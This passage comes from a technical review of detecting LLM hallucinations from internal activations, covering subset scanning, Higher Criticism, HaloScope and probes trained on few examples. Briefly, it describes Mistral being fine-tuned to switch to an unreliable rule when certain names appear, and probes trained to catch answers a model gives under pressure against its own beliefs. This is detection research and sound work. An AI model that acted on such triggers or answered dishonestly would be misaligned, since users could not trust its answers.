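The probe's lead in AUROC was 0.13 to 0.15, and the uncertainty intervals excluded zero for all three models. However, in a pilot test, a probe on a randomly initialised copy of Qwen reached 0.625 by picking up surface features of the text. Wang suggests judging the probes against that figure instead of 0.5. The probe also led on a second dataset, TAT-QA. With only 44 to 74 confident wrong answers per model there, two of the three intervals included zero. Probes trained on one dataset lost 0.07 to 0.16 in AUROC when tested on the other.

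To save computing time, Wang resampled every wrong answer but only 1,500 of the correct ones. Among Qwen's confident answers in that sample, 1,137 of 2,503 (45%) were wrong. Counting each correct answer about 2.8 times, to make up for those left out, lowers the share of wrong answers to the 23% in the table. Without this weighting, the probe's AUPRC would have looked much better than it is.

The overall AUROC of Wang's probe, 0.77, also matches the average of its AUROCs on each type of error, weighted by each type's share. Among Qwen's confident errors, about 38% were wrong calculations (AUROC 0.73), 38% used the wrong figure from the filing (0.76), 11% had the wrong sign (0.76), 4% were off by a power of ten (0.72) and 9% were refusals to answer (0.98). Without the refusals, which are easy to spot, the average would be 0.75.

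Wang then measured what share of the errors reviewers would catch if they had a budget to read a fixed share *B* of all answers, starting with the most suspicious. The number of flags then depends on the budget instead of a threshold, and precision becomes *pR*/*B*. About 30% of all Qwen's FinQA answers were wrong. With a budget of 20%, the probe's ranking caught 45% of the errors, compared with 37% for the model's own true-or-false judgement and 20% for random selection. The probe's precision was therefore 0.30 × 0.45 / 0.20, or about 68%. If only 1% of answers were wrong, even a perfect ranking would give a precision of 5% with that budget, because the reviewers would have found every error long before they finished reading.

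## Finding a small group of false statements without labelled examples

Detectors that judge each output separately raise many false alarms when hallucinations are rare. Another approach is to search a batch of outputs for a group whose activations are unusual in a similar way. Rateike and colleagues did this in 2023 with subset scanning, which compares test statements with a reference set of true statements and needs no examples of false ones. They used OPT-6.7B and Google's older and smaller BERT, so we can't infer from their results what a scan would find in a current model. The results are still useful because the scan's precision did not always follow the formula in the previous section when the share of false statements changed.

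### Ranking activations against true statements

The scan covers one layer at a time. For each neuron (one of the 4,096 numbers in an OPT activation), it compares the test statement's value *z* with the values that the *B* reference statements produced there, and turns the comparison into an empirical p-value:

$$\text{p-value} = \frac{1 + (\text{number of reference values} \geq z)}{1 + B}$$

The reference set held 1,500 true statements about cities. If 29 of them had a value of at least *z*, the p-value is 30/1,501, or 0.02. This is a right-tail p-value, which is small when the test value is unusually high. A left-tail p-value is small when the value is unusually low, and a two-tailed one is small in either case.

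A small p-value on one neuron is weak evidence that a statement is false. If a true statement comes from the same population as the reference set, its value on each neuron is equally likely to take any rank, so its p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and about 5% fall below 0.05. With 800 test statements there are about 3.3 million p-values, so roughly 164,000 would fall below 0.05 even if every statement were true. The scan looks for a set of statements and neurons with more small p-values than chance would produce in a set of that size.

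### Scoring a group of p-values

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) retells a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior researcher remarks that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed a score for the whole collection of tests and called it Higher Criticism. If a group contains *N* p-values and *N*<sub>α</sub> of them are below a level α, the score is

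$$\text{HC}_\alpha = \frac{N_\alpha - \alpha N}{\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

This score is how many standard deviations the count is above what chance predicts, provided the p-values are independent. The psychologist's tests have a score of −0.43, and Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more would be a sign of a real effect. Donoho and Jin take the highest score over a range of significance levels, because nobody knows in advance how extreme the informative p-values will be. Rateike and colleagues try ten levels, from 0.05 to 0.50.

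Suppose that 80 statements and 100 neurons give 8,000 p-values, and 600 are below 0.05 when chance predicts 400. The score is the excess of 200 divided by the standard deviation expected by chance, 19.5, which gives 10.3. If the scan scored all 3.3 million p-values together, the same excess would give a score of only 0.5. So the score is useful only if the scan finds the right group.

The Berk-Jones statistic is an alternative score. With *a* = *N*<sub>α</sub>/*N* as the observed share of small p-values, it is

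$$\text{BJ}_\alpha = N\left[a\ln\frac{a}{\alpha} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-\alpha}\right]$$

When a group has only a slight excess of small p-values, its Berk-Jones score is close to half the square of its Higher Criticism score. The two differ more when a small group has a very large excess. A group of 20 p-values that are all below 0.05 has a Higher Criticism score of 19.5 and a Berk-Jones score of 60. A group of 8,000 with 700 below 0.05 has scores of 15.4 and 98, so the small group ranks higher under Higher Criticism but lower under Berk-Jones.

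Rateike and colleagues chose Higher Criticism because they expected few false statements. They compared the two statistics only on test sets that were at least half anomalous, where the choice made little difference. In one case, precision was 0.88 with both, and recall was 0.94 with one and 0.95 with the other.

### Searching for the highest-scoring group

Scoring every possible group is infeasible because 800 statements have 2<sup>800</sup> subsets. But if the neurons and the level α are fixed, every statement contributes the same number of p-values, so the best group of any given size contains the statements with the largest shares of small p-values. The scan sorts the statements by that share and scores the top one, the top two and so on, for a total of 800 groups.

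In an example with four statements, ten neurons and a significance level of 0.2, each statement would have two p-values below 0.2 on average by chance. The actual counts are 7, 5, 2 and 1.

| Group | Small p-values | Expected by chance | Higher Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 7 | 2 | 3.95 |
| Top 2 | 12 | 4 | 4.47 |
| Top 3 | 14 | 6 | 3.65 |
| All 4 | 15 | 8 | 2.77 |

The scan picks the top two statements. It then holds them fixed, sorts the neurons in the same way, and alternates between statements and neurons until the score stops rising. The search starts from a random choice of both, and it can stop at a group that scores higher than similar groups but isn't the best overall.

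Earlier versions of the method searched only one tail of the distribution. Rateike and colleagues saw that false statements raised the values of some neurons and lowered those of others, so they tried two ways to search both tails. The left-plus-right scan searches each tail separately and flags every statement found in either. The two-tailed scan finds one group, removes its statements, searches the rest again, and flags the statements from all rounds.

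They used three rounds because that number performed best, which they could only know from the labels. For unlabelled data, they suggest adding rounds until the score drops.

### The test on statements about cities

Rateike and colleagues drew ten random test sets of 800 statements, with 80 false statements in each, and averaged the results. They trained the comparison classifier on 1,739 false and 1,688 true statements about other topics. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

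| Model and layer | Detector | Precision | Recall | Share flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 10 | Classifier | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| | Two-tailed scan | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| | Left-plus-right scan | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| BERT, 12 | Classifier | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| | Two-tailed scan | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| | Left-plus-right scan | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
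| OPT, 20 | Classifier | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| | Two-tailed scan | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| | Left-plus-right scan | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| OPT, 24 | Classifier | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| | Two-tailed scan | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| | Left-plus-right scan | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

None of the three detectors worked well on BERT, where the layer 10 classifier flagged true statements as often as false ones. On OPT, all three did better than chance.

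At OPT layer 20, the classifier caught about 59 of the 80 false statements and flagged 180 statements in total. It therefore flagged about 121 of the 720 true ones, a false positive rate of 0.17. If half the statements had been false, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 0.742/(0.742 + 0.167), or 0.82.

The left-plus-right scan at that layer flagged 107 statements, 48 of them false. It had higher precision and lower recall than the classifier, but raising the classifier's threshold could produce a similar trade-off, so these differences alone don't show which detector is better. If the classifier's scores for true and false statements followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that matched the scan's 8% false positive rate would give the classifier a recall of about 59%, compared with the scan's 61%.

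The scan achieved this result without any false examples, but it had 1,500 true statements about the test topic, while the classifier had none. So the comparison can't separate the effect of scanning from the effect of having reference data on the right topic.

The precision of 0.69 at layer 24 is unreliable. It varied widely between draws, with a standard deviation of 0.27, and an appendix table gives 0.19 for what appears to be the same scan on the same layer.

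### Separating prevalence from detection power

Detection power is the probability that a test reports anomalies when a given share of the data is anomalous. A scan should gain power as that share grows. If the rate of small p-values among the anomalous statements stays the same, a group with four times as many anomalous statements scores twice as high. The best score that chance can produce stays about the same, so the anomalous group eventually outscores groups that stand out by chance.

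Precision also rises with prevalence for any detector whose recall and false positive rate stay fixed, so those two rates show which of the two effects is at work. Rateike and colleagues also scanned RealToxicityPrompts, which contains toxic and harmless snippets of web text, and Stereoset, where the anomalies are stereotyped sentences and the normal cases are unrelated sentences. Neither dataset contains hallucinations, but both tests varied the share of anomalies. The figures below are for OPT layer 24, with the false positive rates again calculated from the other figures.

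| Data and scan | Share anomalous | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, two-tailed, one round | 10% | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| | 20% | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| | 50% | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Stereoset, left-plus-right | 10% | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| | 20% | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| | 50% | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, precision quadrupled while recall and the false positive rate barely changed, so the scan got no better at telling toxic text from harmless text. On Stereoset, it did get better at telling stereotyped sentences from the others. When 10% of the sentences were stereotyped, it flagged both kinds about equally often. At 50%, it flagged 93% of the stereotyped sentences and only 13% of the others. If recall and the false positive rate had stayed the same as at 10%, precision at 50% would have been 0.49.

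The scan also gained power on the city statements when more of them were false. With 10% false, a scan of the left tail alone had an average precision of 0.21 (standard deviation 0.27). With 20% false, its precision was 1.00 in every draw, whereas the higher prevalence alone would have raised it to less than 0.4. With 10% false, the scan probably finds the false group in some draws and an accidental group in others. That could also explain why what looks like the same scan had a precision of 0.69 in one table and 0.19 in another.

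Even then, the left-tail scan caught only about a quarter of the false statements. On sets that were half false, a two-tailed scan caught a quarter of them in its first round and another quarter in its second, with no false alarms. The third round flagged about 97 more false statements, along with 87 true ones. This suggests that the false statements form several separate clusters, perhaps because the dataset uses a few sentence templates. If so, the scan may be picking up wording as well as falsehood, and the experiment did not control for that.

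The precision formula cannot convert a scan's result to another prevalence, because a scan's recall and false positive rate depend on the batch. A classifier, by contrast, gives a statement the same score whatever else is in the batch. Measuring how a scan performs when 2% of statements are false requires running it on sets that are 2% false.

A scan returns its highest-scoring group even when every statement is true, so precision and recall don't measure how often it would correctly raise an alarm. Measuring that would require many test sets with only true statements. The alarm threshold would be the score that the top group exceeds in, say, 5% of those sets. Power is the share of test sets containing false statements in which the top group's score exceeds the threshold.

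Tukey's threshold of 2 would be far too low, because the scan picks the best of a huge number of groups and neurons do not vary independently. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) gives an example from genetics, in which the score for a leukaemia dataset had a probability of about 0.00005 under the textbook assumptions but about 0.01 when estimated by shuffling the real data.

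### Why a rare group is easier to detect than to name

Donoho and Jin study a simple model with *n* independent scores. Most come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a small share ε comes from the same distribution shifted up by μ. Someone may want to know whether any scores are shifted, or which ones are.

In one simulation, 1,000 of a million scores are shifted by about 2.04. Flagging every score above 2.04 would catch 500 of the shifted scores, along with about 20,700 ordinary ones. Raising the threshold to 4.08 would catch about 21 shifted scores and 22 ordinary ones. No threshold gives a list that is both mostly correct and reasonably complete.

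But it is easy to tell that some scores are shifted, even though nobody can tell which of the high scores they are. If none were shifted, about 22 scores would exceed 4.08, with a standard deviation of about 5. With the shifted scores, about 43 do, which is more than four standard deviations higher.

The theory makes this exact for large *n*. Write the share as ε = *n*<sup>−β</sup> and the shift as μ = √(2*r* ln *n*), so that a larger β means rarer anomalies and a larger *r* means stronger ones. For β between ½ and 1, the detection boundary is

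$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac{1}{2}, & \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta \le \tfrac{3}{4} \\ \left(1 - \sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac{3}{4} < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

When *n* is large, the best possible test makes almost no errors if *r* is above the boundary, and every test fails if *r* is below it. Higher Criticism also succeeds above the boundary and does not require the number or strength of the anomalies as inputs. Berk-Jones has the same boundary, and *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) notes that it appears to do better than Higher Criticism on samples of realistic size.

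Identifying which scores are anomalies requires a larger *r* than detecting that some exist. A threshold at μ catches half of the *n*<sup>1−β</sup> anomalies, but it also lets through roughly *n*<sup>1−*r*</sup> ordinary scores, which outnumber the anomalies unless *r* is greater than β. If β is 0.6, *r* must exceed 0.1 for detection and 0.6 for identification, so identification needs a shift about 2.4 times as large.

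The condition *r* > β is equivalent to μ > √(2 ln(1/ε)), which does not depend on *n*. If 1% of the scores are anomalous, identifying which ones requires a shift of about 3 standard deviations, however many scores there are. Detecting that some scores are anomalous gets easier with more data. With 800 scores, the detection boundary is at a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations. With a million, a shift of 0.3 is enough to move the average of all the scores by three standard errors.

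By this theory, the false statements in the 2023 test were not rare. Rare means that β exceeds ½, which in a set of 800 statements requires fewer than √800, or about 28, to be false, and each set had 80 false statements.

The theory explains why testing a batch of cases together can reveal more than testing each one separately, but it can't predict how well a scan of activations will work. It assumes one independent number per case, while each statement's activations consist of thousands of correlated numbers. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extended the result well beyond normal distributions. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) says it is unclear whether Higher Criticism can be made optimal for data with several numbers per case.

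### When the reference set is wrong

Rateike and colleagues assumed that every reference statement was true and left impure and mixed reference sets for later work. False statements in the reference set can make other false statements harder to detect. Suppose a neuron's value is higher for every false statement than for any true one. With a clean reference set, all false test statements get p-values close to 0. If 10% of the reference set is false, the p-values of false test statements are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so only half fall below 0.05.

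If the reference set contains the same share of false statements as the test set, even a neuron that responds differently to false statements shows no excess of small p-values. A scan could still detect that the same statements are extreme on many neurons at once, but this is also true of any cluster of similar true statements.

A reference set on the wrong topic causes false alarms. For example, if a neuron's reference values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and falsehood raises its value by 2, then 5% of true statements and 64% of false ones on the reference topic have right-tail p-values below 0.05. If a new topic raises the values of true and false statements alike by 1, these shares become 26% and 91%. When 10% of the statements are false, the precision of a detector that flags every p-value below 0.05 falls from 59% to 28%. Even a set of 800 true statements on the new topic would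 have a Higher Criticism score of 27 on this neuron.

EleutherAI, a research group, tested what happens when reference and test data differ. It fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer accurately when one set of names appeared in the prompt and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when another set appeared. The reference set contained only easy questions from the accurate condition. The test set contained hard questions with names that had not appeared before, and the detector had to identify the cases where the model followed the rule of thumb.

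Mahalanobis distance from the reference activations had an average AUROC of 0.87. The local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours, had 0.85. A method that could also use the whole unlabelled test set reached 0.94.

Despite their averages, all the methods struggled on two datasets, sciq and sentiment. In sciq, more than 95% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and more than 95% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so the reference set was a poor match for the test set. In a dataset about city populations, the main direction of variation at layer 16 separated normal from anomalous cases, and the second separated the reference data from normal test data. A plain distance measure combines these two differences, but a method that uses the whole test set may be able to distinguish them.

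These models learned their bad answers by deliberate training, which probably makes them easier to detect than ordinary hallucinations.

### Working without a reference set

HaloScope needs no set of known true statements. It starts from a model's unlabelled answers, of which an unknown share π are hallucinations, and subtracts the average activation from each. It then finds the directions along which the remaining activations vary most, and gives answer *i* the score

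$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j \,(f_i \cdot v_j)^2$$

Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the answer's activation after the subtraction, *v*<sub>j</sub> is the *j*-th direction, σ<sub>j</sub> measures how much the activations vary along it, and *k* is the number of directions. Answers that score above a threshold are labelled hallucinated and the rest truthful. A small neural network is then trained on these guessed labels.

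The method assumes that hallucinations lie further from the average than truthful answers do. If every truthful answer is at 0 along a single direction and every hallucination is at 1, the average is π, the fraction of hallucinations. Truthful answers then have a squared distance of π² from the average, and hallucinations have (1 − π)². If 10% of answers are hallucinations, these distances are 0.01 and 0.81, and the method labels the answers correctly. At 50% the distances are equal, and at 70% truthful answers are further from the average, so the labels are reversed.

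Very rare hallucinations cause a different problem. In the same example, the variance along the direction is π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when half the answers are hallucinations and 0.01 when 1% are. At 1%, differences in topic or length could easily cause more variance than that, and HaloScope would then label the answers by topic or length.

With Llama 2 7B, *HaloScope* reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on four question sets. On TruthfulQA it scored 0.79, compared with 0.81 for the same classifier trained with real labels. But the method still used 100 labelled validation questions to choose the layer, number of directions and threshold.

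The paper also scored TruthfulQA answers using directions found on TriviaQA, which lowered AUROC by only about 0.02. The final classifier was still trained on TruthfulQA answers, so this only partly tested the method on a new topic. The paper lists large differences between the unlabelled data and the test data as a limitation.

### Later tests of label-free detectors

Later comparisons often use the name "HaloScope" for a method that differs from the original. Li and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the number of directions and to train the classifier, so their HaloScope score depends on labels. *SpanUQ* (2026) uses the name for a logistic regression on compressed activations, fitted to about 17,000 training sequences, and reports an average AUROC of 0.82. In *HalluSAE* (2026), HaloScope scored 3 to 6 points lower on TriviaQA than on HaluEval, the training dataset, on all three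 reported measures. Half the examples in both test sets were hallucinations, so these results don't show how well the method works when hallucinations are rare.

*Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) found that the label-free detectors CCS and MIND mostly did worse than simply asking Llama 3.1 8B whether a statement is true. The paper's own method, also trained without labels, beat the best baseline by 3 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on three datasets. On RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that none of the 22 detection methods they tried was significantly better than chance.

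## Training a detector on few hallucinated examples

Label-free detectors mostly did poorly in these comparisons, and there is a theoretical reason to expect that. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, in a formal model of the task, that a detector usually can't learn to recognise hallucinations from correct statements alone, but can if it also gets labelled false ones. It leaves open how many false ones are enough. The number matters when hallucinations are rare, because someone who checks 1,000 outputs by hand might find only five.

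### Imbalance in training and in testing

The share of hallucinations in the training data affects the detector, while the share in the test data affects precision and AUPRC even if the detector stays the same. In *Class Imbalance in Anomaly Detection*, Pezzicoli, Ros and colleagues (2025) use an exactly solvable mathematical model to separate the effects of imbalance in the training data, imbalance in the test data, and imbalance intrinsic to the task. They find that any of the three can matter most, depending on the problem.

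An experiment's training and test sets can differ in how balanced they are. Rateike and colleagues trained their classifier on roughly equal numbers of true and false statements, then tested it on sets that were 10% false. Most of the experiments below on scarce training examples instead train on imbalanced sets and test on balanced ones.

*SHAM-Bench* (2026) shows that the share of hallucinated examples in training can carry over to a detector's predictions on new data. It covers detectors that read text and mark the hallucinated parts. One detector, trained on a dataset in which 96% of the examples contained hallucinations, marked too much text when the test answers contained few hallucinations. Another was trained on summaries with low hallucination rates, and its predictions stayed low whatever the test data contained.

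### Why extra correct examples help

The mean-difference probe makes it easy to calculate what extra correct examples are worth. Its direction, the difference between the two class averages, is noisy because each average comes from a limited sample. If activations within each class vary with covariance Σ, the average of *n* independent examples has covariance Σ/*n*. The two averages are independent, so their covariances add. With *n*<sub>h</sub> hallucinated and *n*<sub>c</sub> correct examples, the noise in the direction is

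$$\text{Cov}(\hat\theta) = \Sigma\left(\frac{1}{n_h} + \frac{1}{n_c}\right)$$

With five examples of each class, the factor in brackets is 0.4. Increasing the correct examples from 5 to 1,750 lowers it to 0.2006, which halves the noise. No number of correct examples can lower it below 0.2, because the five hallucinated examples alone contribute 1/5. Ten examples of each class also give 0.2, so adding unlimited correct examples helps about as much as doubling a small balanced set. Ten correct examples for each hallucinated one provide 90% of the possible reduction.

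The effect on AUROC depends on how large the noise is compared with the real difference between the classes. Suppose activations have *d* independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and hallucinations differ from correct outputs by a shift of length δ. If *v* is the factor in brackets and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{2(\delta^2 + d\,v)}}\right)$$

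The table uses made-up values of δ = 3 and *d* = 100, for which a noiseless direction would have an AUROC of 0.983.

| Hallucinated | Correct | Noise factor | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.400 | 0.818 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.220 | 0.873 |
| 5 | 1,750 | 0.201 | 0.881 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.881 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.020 | 0.972 |
| 100 | 1,750 | 0.011 | 0.978 |

The extra correct examples raise AUROC by 0.06 with five hallucinated examples but by less than 0.01 with a hundred. They roughly halve the noise in both cases, but with a hundred hallucinated examples there is little noise to begin with.

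This calculation assumes that the classes differ mainly in their averages. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested this assumption in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, using three models of about 7 billion parameters and three datasets of paired examples. When they removed the mean-difference direction from the activations, detection fell to chance.

Extra correct examples can also help estimate Σ, and this benefit has no such limit. The noise-corrected probe needs this estimate, and Σ has about 8.4 million separate entries when each activation has 4,096 numbers. If correct and hallucinated outputs vary in the same way around their averages, correct examples alone can supply the estimate. Lee and colleagues found that a noise-corrected probe with a stabilised estimate of Σ closed about 73% of the gap between a one-dimensional classifier and one that used every dimension.

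### Logistic regression and class weights

Logistic regression has a similar limitation. A 2007 result by the statistician Art Owen implies that if the number of correct examples grows without limit while the hallucinated ones stay fixed, the probe's weights depend on the hallucinated examples only through their average. *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (2022) builds on this result.

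*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves that the uncertainty of the weights shrinks with the number of rare examples, not the total number of examples. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many hallucinations, no matter how many correct examples there are. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends this result to nonlinear models.

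Many researchers nevertheless delete correct examples until the classes are equal. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which trains probes to detect invented authors, titles and dates in references, does this so that a probe can't get high accuracy by always predicting the more common class. Wang shows that deleting correct examples has almost no effect on the precision of the probe's weights if many more correct than hallucinated examples remain, but can make the weights less precise if the numbers end up similar. Wang recommends that anyone who deletes examples train without weighting the remaining ones, then apply the prevalence correction to the constant *b*.

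Class weighting keeps every example but makes mistakes on the rare class count for more. With a penalty on large weights, the probe minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i c_i\,\ell_i$$

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the loss on example *i*, which is −ln *p* for a hallucination and −ln(1 − *p*) for a correct output. *C* sets the weight of the data relative to the penalty, and *c*<sub>i</sub> is the class weight. The "balanced" setting in scikit-learn's *compute_class_weight* sets each class's weight to the total number of examples divided by twice the number in that class. With 5 hallucinated and 1,750 correct examples, the weights are 175.5 and 0.50, so each hallucination counts 350 times as much as a correct output. *Grounding Probes* uses this setting with *C* = 1.

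Without class weights, a probe that ignores the activations and gives every example a 0.3% chance of being a hallucination has a total loss of only 34. The penalty could then easily outweigh any reduction in loss from learning to recognise the five hallucinations. With balanced weights, the best probe that ignores the activations gives every example a 50% chance and has a loss of 1,216, so using the activations can reduce the loss far more.

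Weighting adds no information about hallucinations, however. Counting an example 350 times is the same as copying it 350 times, and Wang shows that copying the rare examples can make the probe's estimated weights less precise than not copying them. Unweighted logistic regression already estimates the weights as precisely as possible when its model is right and the data are plentiful. But Wang's theory assumes many more rare examples than weights, so experiments are a better guide for a probe with 4,096 weights and five hallucinations. A weighted probe's probabilities also need correcting for how common hallucinations are where the probe is used.

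### Experiments with one to ten positives

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether extra negative examples help when positives are scarce. Their positives were spam emails and dishonest answers, not hallucinations. For spam, they trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations for Enron emails. For honesty, they used Llama 3.3 70B and MASK, a benchmark that gives a model a neutral question, then pressures it to give an answer it doesn't believe.

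They compared balanced training sets with sets that had the same positives but more negatives, fixed at 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. The linear probes used balanced class weights, which worked better than drawing the rare examples more often. Each cell in the table shows how much the extra negatives changed the average score of the five best probes, followed by the change in recall at a 1% false positive rate.

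| Test data | 1–10 positives | 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | +0.045 AUROC, +0.093 recall | 0.000 AUROC, +0.015 recall |
| Honesty | +0.055 AUROC, +0.034 recall | +0.007 AUROC, +0.041 recall |
| SMS spam, after training on emails | +0.012 AUROC, −0.031 recall | −0.011 AUROC, −0.059 recall |

As the noise calculation predicts, the AUROC gains in the first two rows are clear with a few positives and almost zero with 50 or more. On text messages, the benefit nearly disappeared and recall fell. This may be because a probe trained on 1,750 ordinary emails learns what ordinary emails look like, which is less useful for text messages.

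Every test set was half positive, which is sensible for comparing training methods, but precision in use has to be calculated separately. At 1% prevalence and a 1% false positive rate, even a probe that caught every positive would have a precision of only about 50%.

The honesty test is the closer of the two to hallucination, but Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before it came under pressure. When a model hallucinates, it often hasn't learned the right answer, so there may be no conflict between belief and output for a probe to find.

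### Synthetic positives

A language model can also write more positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked for new ones that differed in structure. Doubling the number of spam emails this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.104, on average, for the five best probes. This was about as good as doubling the number of real emails.

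Performance usually fell when the number of synthetic emails reached 10 or 20 times the original number, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other, so the probes may have learned GPT-4o-mini's style. Probes that compare an activation with the average of each class were affected most, probably because a large batch of similar emails can move the average. The noise formula counts near-copies towards *n*<sub>h</sub> as if they were independent examples, so it underestimates the real noise.

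Synthetic hallucinations carry an additional risk. They are supplied answers, written by a model that was asked to answer falsely, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results on HaluEval suggest that a probe may learn how such answers are worded instead of whether they are false.

When real examples are scarce, mixing them with synthetic ones is probably safer than relying on either alone. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes trained on both did better than probes trained only on examples from deployment. The advantage shrank as the number of real examples grew, but remained at 256.

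### A broader test of imbalance

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested a different remedy for scarce data, giving the probe better inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number stands for one recognisable concept, so a probe would need only a few of them and could learn from fewer examples.

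They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar, and trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token. They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in 19 steps, using the same share in the training and test sets. In another experiment, they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024.

For each task, they chose the best of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and boosted trees, by validation score. They then repeated the choice with sparse-autoencoder probes added and checked whether the test AUROC improved. On average it did not, at any share of positives or any training set size. The sparse-autoencoder probes had a fair chance to improve it, because they had the best validation score on up to 40 of the tasks.

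They also trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered data, such as translated text. Logistic regression generally performed better on the altered data than probes that used sparse autoencoder features. One such feature identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 when the text was in French, because it was responding to the English phrase.

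The results support ordinary logistic regression as a default, but they provide little evidence about hallucinations. Only a few of the tasks involve truth, such as telling right from wrong answers to science questions. A 5% share can also mean more than a handful of positives, since 5% of 1,000 examples is 50. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim's results, extra negatives barely matter with that many positives.

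### Varying the number of hallucinated examples

Studies of hallucination detectors usually vary the number of examples in both classes together. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) trains its detector on 50 to 1,000 examples, always half of them hallucinated. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) also uses equal classes, for a model that answers questions about which objects are in an image. With 50 tokens of each class, its detector had an AUROC of 0.936, within 0.033 of its score with all the training data. With 500 of each, the gap was 0.013. These results suggest that a few dozen hallucinations can be enough on a narrow task, but they don't show how much a large supply of correct examples would help.

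Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, came closer by changing the mix of classes. Their method adds a single vector to Llama 3.1 8B's activations at an early layer and trains it until truthful and hallucinated answers form separate clusters at the last layer. It then labels the 128 unlabelled answers it is most confident about, adds them to the training data and trains again.

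With 32 labelled answers from TruthfulQA, the method had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.855 when every training answer had a label. The 32 answers normally had the same mix of truthful and hallucinated as the unlabelled data. An even mix lowered AUROC to 0.828, and reversing the mix lowered it to 0.821. On science questions, AUROC fell from 0.858 to about 0.826 in both cases. These effects are small, but the mix also determines how many unlabelled answers the method labels as hallucinated, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from having more or fewer hallucinated examples. Park and colleagues also used another 100 questions to choose the method's settings, so the labelling work went beyond the 32 answers.

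The number of examples needed also depends on how many kinds of hallucination there are. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, half of them positive, for three tasks: detecting high-stakes situations, detecting harmful replies, and detecting whether a reply followed the user's instructions. Failures in the third task included contradicting a supplied source and embellishing a text, which are forms of hallucination.

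Checkervarty measured how many examples a probe needed to make half of its eventual gain in AUROC. The median was 22 for the first two tasks and 164 for instructions. But when a probe learned only one kind of case, the median was just 7 to 11 for all three tasks. Instructions needed more data mainly because examples of one kind of failure did little to help the probe detect the others. With real conversations, an instruction probe trained on one kind of failure had an AUROC of only 0.59 on the other kinds, compared with 0.87 for high-stakes situations.

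Five hallucinations that all involve misquoted documents may therefore be a reasonable start for training a detector to catch misquoted documents, but nearly useless for training it to catch invented details. Someone with a few examples of each kind can check this before deployment by training on one kind and testing on the others.

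## Testing on topics left out of training

Checkervarty's instruction probes did poorly on the kinds of failure missing from their training data, and a test set that mixed all the kinds together would have hidden this. To interpret a published score, a reader needs to know what the researchers kept out of the training data.

### What different tests leave out

The easiest test is a random split. Researchers shuffle their labelled examples, train on perhaps 70% of them and test on the rest, so every topic and sentence pattern appears in both sets. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, did this with true and false statements about animals. All four types of probe they tried on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 1.0.

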